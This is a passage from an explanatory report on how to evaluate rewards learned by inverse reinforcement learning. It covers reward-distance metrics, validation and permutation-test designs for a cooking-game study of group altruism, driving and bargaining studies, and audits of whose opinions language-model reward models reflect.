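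Oliveira and colleagues' network could learn something close to this bonus, because its inputs include the cook's position relative to the onion store, where both paths begin. However, they write only that they applied min-max normalisation "per trajectory step", and do not state which rewards they used to find the minimum and maximum. The toy case therefore shows a weakness in this type of metric, but does not show that their results are wrong.

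A safer measure would compare the total rewards of whole paths. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which ranks paths by total discounted reward under each of two rewards and measures how often the rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In tasks that continue indefinitely, shaping preserves these rankings if all the paths have the same distribution of starting situations. The cooking-game traces stop too early for this to hold, because shaping can add different amounts to a trace that ends with an onion on the counter and one that ends with an onion in the pot. Comparing whole rounds would largely avoid the problem.

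The coefficient can compare a learned reward with a person's rankings as well as with a true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 specialists to adjust the reward for a simulated moon lander so that it matched an expert's preferences. Six of the specialists saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five specialists' rewards.

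However, a ranking can be too coarse to measure altruism. A spiteful cook and a fairly altruistic one may both rank keeping an onion above sharing it. The coefficient would then be 1 for that comparison, even though the cooks' altruism weights are far apart.

### Three measures, three rankings

Besides regret, researchers can measure the error in a parameter such as the altruism weight λ, or the divergence between policies, which is how much the predicted action probabilities differ from the true ones. Any two of these measures can rank learned rewards differently.

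Suppose the other cook gains 2 from an onion and the giver loses 1. The true λ is 0.55 and the true consistency β is 5, so the noisy-choice formula gives a sharing rate of 62 percent. The table compares three learned models. Regret is calculated for an agent that always takes the option with the highest learned reward.

| Learned λ | Assumed β | Error in λ | Predicted sharing | Regret per onion |
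|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 0.10 | 38% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.40 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 0 | 99% | 0 |

The model with λ = 0.45 is closer to the truth than the one with λ = 0.95 in both its altruism weight and its predicted sharing rate. But it has higher regret, because sharing is worth slightly more than keeping and, of the two, only the model with λ = 0.95 gets that right. The model with β = 50 has exactly the right λ, but its predicted sharing rate is further from the truth than that of the model with λ = 0.45.

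The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much the cooks care about one another needs a small error in λ. A designer predicting how many onions will cross the counter needs a small divergence between policies, and an agent acting on a cook's behalf needs low regret. The last two goals can conflict, as they did for behaviour cloning in the simulated kitchen with three chefs.

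EPIC, DARD and STARC are meant to track regret, so they cannot replace a direct check of λ. They also ignore the reward's scale, so they cannot show whether a model has the right β.

### Errors in the few situations that matter

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, called Mirage, to show how a distance between rewards can miss a serious error. Mirage matched the true reward in a simulated maze except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using moves from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from comparisons between recordings.

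| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward earned −5.2. When the rewards were compared using only random moves or only expert moves, Mirage looked much closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons did, although agents trained on Mirage did far worse. Neither the random agent nor the expert went near the false goal often enough to reveal the error. Mixing random and expert moves revealed it, because the expert moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves took it off the direct route.

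An error about altruism can be just as hard to detect, because cooks spend most of their time walking, stirring and delivering soup. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 moves, and after standardising, the true reward is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The learned reward matches the true reward on 990 moves but has the wrong sign on the other ten, which are all the decisions about sharing. The correlation is still 0.98, and the EPIC distance is only 0.1.

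Giving the sharing decisions half the total weight reduces the correlation to 0 and raises the distance to 0.71. For the sharing decisions alone, the distance is 1. These values hold if each kind of decision also contains equal numbers of 1s and −1s.

Regret can hide the same error. If the best policy in a kitchen earns 100 more reward than the worst, and decisions about sharing account for only 2 of that difference, an agent that gets every sharing decision wrong may lose only 2 percent of the difference. Researchers who want to know whether a method has learned altruism should therefore report the distance for sharing decisions as well as the distance for the whole environment.

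STARC is well suited to this weighting because its proofs allow any norm (a rule for measuring the overall size of a reward), including one that counts some moves more heavily than others. Its regret guarantees still hold as long as every move keeps some weight, though the constants change. For EPIC, Skalse and colleagues warn that some of the theoretical results no longer hold if removing shaping and calculating the correlation use different distributions, such as a broad sample for the first step and a narrower one for the second.

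The researchers would have to choose the weights before seeing the results, since they could otherwise make almost any reward look good or bad. In the cooking game, the important decisions come when a cook holds an onion that the other cook could use. A simulation can start many rounds from those situations, with the other cook near or far from the onions and the pots empty or nearly full. This would test the learned reward across the conditions that should affect sharing, without waiting for each to arise in ordinary play.

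## How is fidelity judged when the true reward is unknown?

Oliveira and colleagues had no true reward to compare with the rewards they learned. Researchers in this position can check how well a learned reward predicts the group's behaviour, and whether it predicts that behaviour better than a simpler explanation does. Accurate predictions alone are weak evidence of fidelity, because in the cooking game a program that always predicted that people would keep their onions would be right 84 percent of the time.

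### Four measures of fit

The easiest measure compares averages, such as how often an onion lies on the shared counter when people play and when the agent plays. For a maximum entropy reward, these averages are almost guaranteed to agree on the training data, because the fitting loop stops only when they match. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* explains that the gap between observed and expected totals is the slope of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded behaviour. The averages therefore match at the point where the recordings are as probable as the model can make them. Comparing averages on the training data thus tests only whether training worked.

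Matching averages are better evidence of fidelity when they come from new people, or from a quantity that wasn't used in fitting. For example, researchers could compare how often people and agents share just after the bot has called for help. An agent with the right overall sharing rate would fail this check if people respond to calls and the agent does not.

The log-likelihood is also more informative for people outside the training data. If a new participant shares two of ten onions, a model that predicts 20 percent sharing has a log-likelihood of 2 ln 0.2 + 8 ln 0.8 = −5.00, and a model that predicts 10 percent has −5.45. The participant's record is 1.6 times as probable under the 20 percent model, which is weak evidence from one person but adds up over hundreds.

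As with distances between rewards, researchers should score the sharing decisions separately, because steps across the floor would otherwise dominate the score. They also have to keep some randomness in the policy. A policy that always takes the best action gives every other action zero probability, so a single unexpected action makes the log-likelihood minus infinity. Even then, the spiteful, indifferent and altruistic cooks who all share 16 percent of their onions would have identical scores.

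A distance between distributions shows whether the agent's sharing varies from round to round in the same way that people's sharing varies from person to person. To compute the Wasserstein distance, researchers rank the people from least to most generous, do the same with an equal number of the agent's rounds, and average the gaps in sharing between people and rounds of the same rank. If a fifth of the people share everything and the rest share nothing, while the agent shares a fifth of its onions in every round, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two halves of the same group will also differ slightly by chance, so the distance between them is a natural baseline for judging the agent's distance from the group. The measure ignores circumstances, so an agent that shared only when the other cook had no use for an onion could still match the distribution perfectly.

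Oliveira and colleagues checked their training with the mean squared error between the agent's path and the human's. This error can be lower for an agent that misrepresents the group. The participants shared 16 percent of their onions, so if each of the agent's paths is compared with a randomly chosen human path, an agent that never shares goes to the same destination as the person 84 percent of the time. An agent that shares at the participants' rate matches only 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), because it seldom shares when the person does. The error also counts a cook who takes the right route one step late as wrong at nearly every step.

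*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports three measures for human drivers. During training, the log-likelihood rose and levelled off while the difference in average features shrank, as expected mathematically. The third measure, "human likeness", is the distance between the end of the driver's path and the nearest endpoint among the three most probable predictions. This is sensible on a highway, where a driver could end up almost anywhere. But in a kitchen with only two destinations, three predictions could easily include both, and every group would then seem well predicted.

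### What should a score be compared with?

The most direct comparison is with a pooled model, which learns one reward from both groups. If 0.24 and 0.14 are again treated as sharing probabilities, a pooled model would predict that everyone shares 17.7 percent of the time. A model that predicted 24 percent for Latino participants and 14 percent for White participants would assign an average person's ten choices a probability only about 8 percent higher than the pooled model would. A model given only a person's group can't do much better than this in the original kitchen. A much larger improvement would suggest that information about the test participants had leaked into training.

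Comparing inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning shows whether learning a reward adds anything to copying people's actions. The two methods should do about equally well in the original kitchen, so they are better compared in a rearranged kitchen where real people have also played.

Sorting the participants in other ways could show whether ethnicity is the label that matters. Researchers could train one reward on men and another on women, and see whether these predict new participants as well as the Latino-trained and White-trained rewards do. They could also sort people by skill, using speed in the tutorial as the measure. Soups delivered in Round 1 would be a poor measure because sharing reduces the number of soups. A third option is to sort by recruitment platform, since 203 participants came from Prolific, 59 from Positly and 38 from MTurk, and people on these platforms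 may differ in how seriously they take an unpaid score.

Alsharif, in *A comparative analysis of distracted and non-distracted pedestrian dynamics in urban intersections*, used inverse reinforcement learning to study both groups at two intersections in Vancouver. If distraction changes how people cross, two cities could also seem to have different walking cultures only because more people in one of them are looking at their phones.

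Repeated training runs show how much of a difference comes from the training itself. In the cooking-game study, Oliveira and colleagues used population-based training, which trains several copies of a program with different settings and replaces the worse copies with variants of the better ones. Because each run already involves selection, a fair repetition would have to restart the whole process, not just retrain the best copy.

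### Testing each reward on both groups

The clearest test of group-specific learning would be to use each group's reward to predict the choices of unseen members of both groups. The table shows invented average log-likelihoods for ten choices, assuming that the groups share 24 and 14 percent of their onions and that each reward predicts its own group's rate exactly.

| Reward learned from | Unseen Latino participants | Unseen White participants |
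|---|---|---|
| Latino participants | −5.51 | −4.36 |
| White participants | −5.86 | −4.05 |

The right comparison is down each column, between the two rewards' predictions for the same group of participants. White participants are easier to predict with either reward because they nearly always keep their onions, so someone comparing along the rows would wrongly conclude that the Latino-trained reward describes White participants better than Latino ones.

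In each column, the reward learned from the same group scores higher, by 0.35 for Latino participants and 0.31 for White participants, as it should if group-specific learning works. If the White-trained reward scored higher in both columns, it would be the better reward overall, perhaps because it was learned from data on 190 people instead of 110. If a pooled reward beat both, the groups would be too similar, or the samples too small, for separate rewards to be worthwhile.

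The table can't show whether the method learned each group's reward or only copied its habits. Two cloned policies with the same sharing rates would get exactly the same scores, and the combined advantage of 0.66 only reflects that one group shares one more onion in ten. Testing whether the rewards predict how each group adapts would require a table for a new kitchen where the groups' members have also played.

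### A test with 300 participants

Researchers could fill in a real version of this table with recordings that Oliveira and colleagues already have. They would divide the participants into five sets of 60, each with 22 Latino and 38 White members, and predict each set using a model trained on the other four.

Researchers would have to hold out whole people. The average participant handled about ten onions, so dividing the traces at random would put nearly everyone in both the training and test data, and a flexible model could do well by recognising how each person moves. Treating every onion as independent would also make the results look too precise. If the published averages are proportions of onions, sharing varied about twice as much between people as chance alone would produce, so the error bars would be about half as wide as they should be.

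Each round of training has 88 Latino and 152 White participants, so the researchers should use only 88 of the White participants. Otherwise, the White-trained reward may score better just because it was trained on more data. They should also choose the network's inputs and settings without using the test participants' data. Oliveira and colleagues adjusted their 18 inputs based on training results from all 300 participants, so reusing those inputs would slightly inflate the test results.

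The researchers then score each held-out person with both rewards and average over people, so that quick players don't count for more. Suppose the combined advantage of the own-group rewards is 0.66, as in the invented table. The researchers repeatedly shuffle the 110 Latino and 190 White labels among the participants and redo everything, including the training, to see how often an advantage this large would arise if the labels meant nothing. If four of 999 shuffles produce an advantage of at least 0.66, the P value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding one to each number counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements.

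A low P value from this procedure could still be due to gender, because the shuffling also removes the difference in the groups' proportions of men. Shuffling the labels separately among women and men would fix this. In every shuffle, 57 of the 205 women and 53 of the 95 men would receive a Latino label, as in the real sample. The shuffled groups would then have the same proportions of men as the real ones, so a larger advantage in the real data would need an explanation other than this difference in gender.

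All this takes a lot of computing, because each shuffle requires ten trained rewards, one per group for each of the five splits, and 999 shuffles require almost 10,000. If each reward takes an hour to train, that is more than a year on one machine or about four days on a hundred. A model with only an altruism weight, a consistency parameter and a penalty for walking would train much faster, and may suit such a small dataset better than a neural network.

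The P value doesn't show how large or certain the advantage is, so the researchers should also report an interval. If people varied as much as Oliveira and colleagues' standard deviations imply, the advantage of 0.66 would have a standard error of about 0.20 and a 95 percent interval from 0.26 to 1.06. This interval accounts for differences between people but not between training runs. If repeated runs on the same data gave advantages with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one run in eleven would reverse the result. The average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of 0.16.

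Oliveira and colleagues report no predictions for held-out people, and no pooled model, cloned policy, shuffled labels or repeated runs. Their only reference points are the all-sharing and no-sharing agents. They chose their sample size with a power analysis of the difference in people's sharing, based on their first 100 participants. That sample may be too small to detect a difference between two learned rewards, which also contain noise from training.

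### Going back to the group

Testing whether a reward captures anything general would require members of both groups to play a new game, such as the Keep or Donate task, which only simulated agents have played so far. Predicting how more people act in the same kitchen can't show this. If the groups differed by 0.4 standard deviations in the new game too, testing about 100 people from each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

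The researchers should publish the agents' expected donation rates before anyone plays, because they matched onions to money by hand and could easily find a more flattering match after seeing the results. They should predict rates because a prediction of only which group donates more would be right half the time by luck. It would also help if the same people played both games for several rounds. If those who shared more onions did not donate more money, the kitchen game would be a poor way to learn about donations, even if the group averages were in the right order.

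A survey like Krupka and Weber's would test whether each reward also reflects what the group approves of. Group members could watch short clips without knowing who or what was playing, and judge whether the cook played like someone from their community. The clips should include real participants, since raters may rely on a stereotype of their own group. By the rough bell-curve estimate, a rater who always guessed that the more generous of two cooks was Latino would be right only about 61 percent of the time. If raters picked out the Latino-trained agent 90 percent of the time, its play would be more typical of the group than that of real members. Oliveira and colleagues agree that someone should check whether such a model reflects values people hold, but they report no survey or ratings of this kind.

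### Drivers, pedestrians and bargainers

Other researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to compare real populations, mostly by studying how people drive. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares highway driving in Germany, China and the USA. Its method divides driving into an "archetype" common to all drivers and a set of weights for the local culture. The researchers trained a model on German data and applied it to the other countries, either unchanged or with weights re-estimated from a small local sample (1.33 percent of the Chinese data or 2.2 percent of the American data).

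The table gives the errors in time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit another if both kept their speed. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on local data alone.

| Model | Error in China | Error in the USA |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, local weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local network, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
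| Local network, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The German weights predicted foreign drivers much worse than local weights did, as expected if driving cultures differ. But traffic speeds also differed: the German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second, and the foreign cars at 0 to 25. The slowest third of drivers averaged about 8 km/h in China and 11 km/h in the USA, which on a highway means a traffic jam. Weights learned in a jam will predict other drivers in a jam better than weights learned on an open road, whatever the country. Testing the German weights on a congested German road would control for this.

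Some of the published error values also look like mistakes. For both countries, Lu and colleagues report identical mean squared errors for forward speed and forward acceleration, and identical ones for sideways speed and sideways acceleration, although speed and acceleration are different quantities.

The same difficulty affects *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024), which models encounters between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles in four cities. Las Vegas had the most competitive encounters and Singapore the least, with Boston and Pittsburgh in between. The streets and the vehicles' programming may also differ between cities, so the ranking describes the encounters more reliably than it describes the pedestrians' attitudes.

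Bargaining games avoid this problem because everyone faces the same choices. Nouri, Georgila and Traum studied the Ultimatum Game in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. They learned how much weight members of each culture put on several individual and social factors. In later work with players from four cultures, they found that the learned weights explained behaviour better than random weights or pure self-interest did. Each culture's weights also did better than the other cultures' weights in games against opponents from that culture. The cooking-game study has yet to test for this own-group advantage. However, a player's weights in a single game may reflect local expectations about fair offers more than concern for the other player.

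### Whose opinions do language-model reward models reflect?

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. There is no true reward to check the reward models against, so auditors compare them with opinion surveys or with one another.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models using 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle converted each model's scores for the answers into percentages, using the same exponential rule as the noisy-choice formula, and measured their Wasserstein distance from the percentages of people who chose each answer. This distance determines an alignment score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible distance.

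Alignment varied more between models than between groups. On a second dataset, of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, the models' alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of the groups by alignment was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. Alignment was highest with people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may align with different groups.

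The alignment scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect how a model ranks answers. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question and a model scores yes 0.4 higher than no. The exponential rule converts this into 60 percent, a perfect match. If the model's scores were all ten times larger, the rule would give 98 percent and an alignment of 0.62. Some of the difference in alignment between models may therefore come from scale. The similar rankings of groups are harder to attribute to scale, although a model with nearly equal scores for every answer will tend to match whichever group is most evenly divided. A model with random scores would be a useful baseline for testing whether this effect explains the similarity.

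In Elle's tests, describing a demographic group in the prompt hardly helped reward models represent its views, and most matched the group better without the description. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) also reports significant limitations in reward models' ability to follow a given value profile, based on about 166,000 evaluations. Its profiles use two dimensions from the World Values Survey that explain 70 to 75 percent of the variation in values between cultures, but much less is known about how well these dimensions describe individuals.

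*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests reward models on knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures. Three human annotators checked 200 sets of answers for each culture. One leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 78.1 percent in German and 67.6 percent in Arabic. As with the columns of the cross-group table, these scores are hard to compare across languages because the Arabic questions may be harder. Comparing several models on the Arabic questions is safer.

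The strongest warning for anyone comparing two groups' rewards comes from an experiment that kept the human data the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The language models already showed the same difference before any preference training.

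Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same settings and human choices for both. With about 77,000 choices, the gap in values between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 choices, which still did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen.

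Two rewards learned from the same people can therefore express different values. If Christian and colleagues had trained the Llama model on one culture's choices and the Gemma model on another's, the difference could easily have been mistaken for a cultural one. The cooking-game networks had no pretraining from which to inherit values, but they started from random weights and had only 2,958 traces to correct them.
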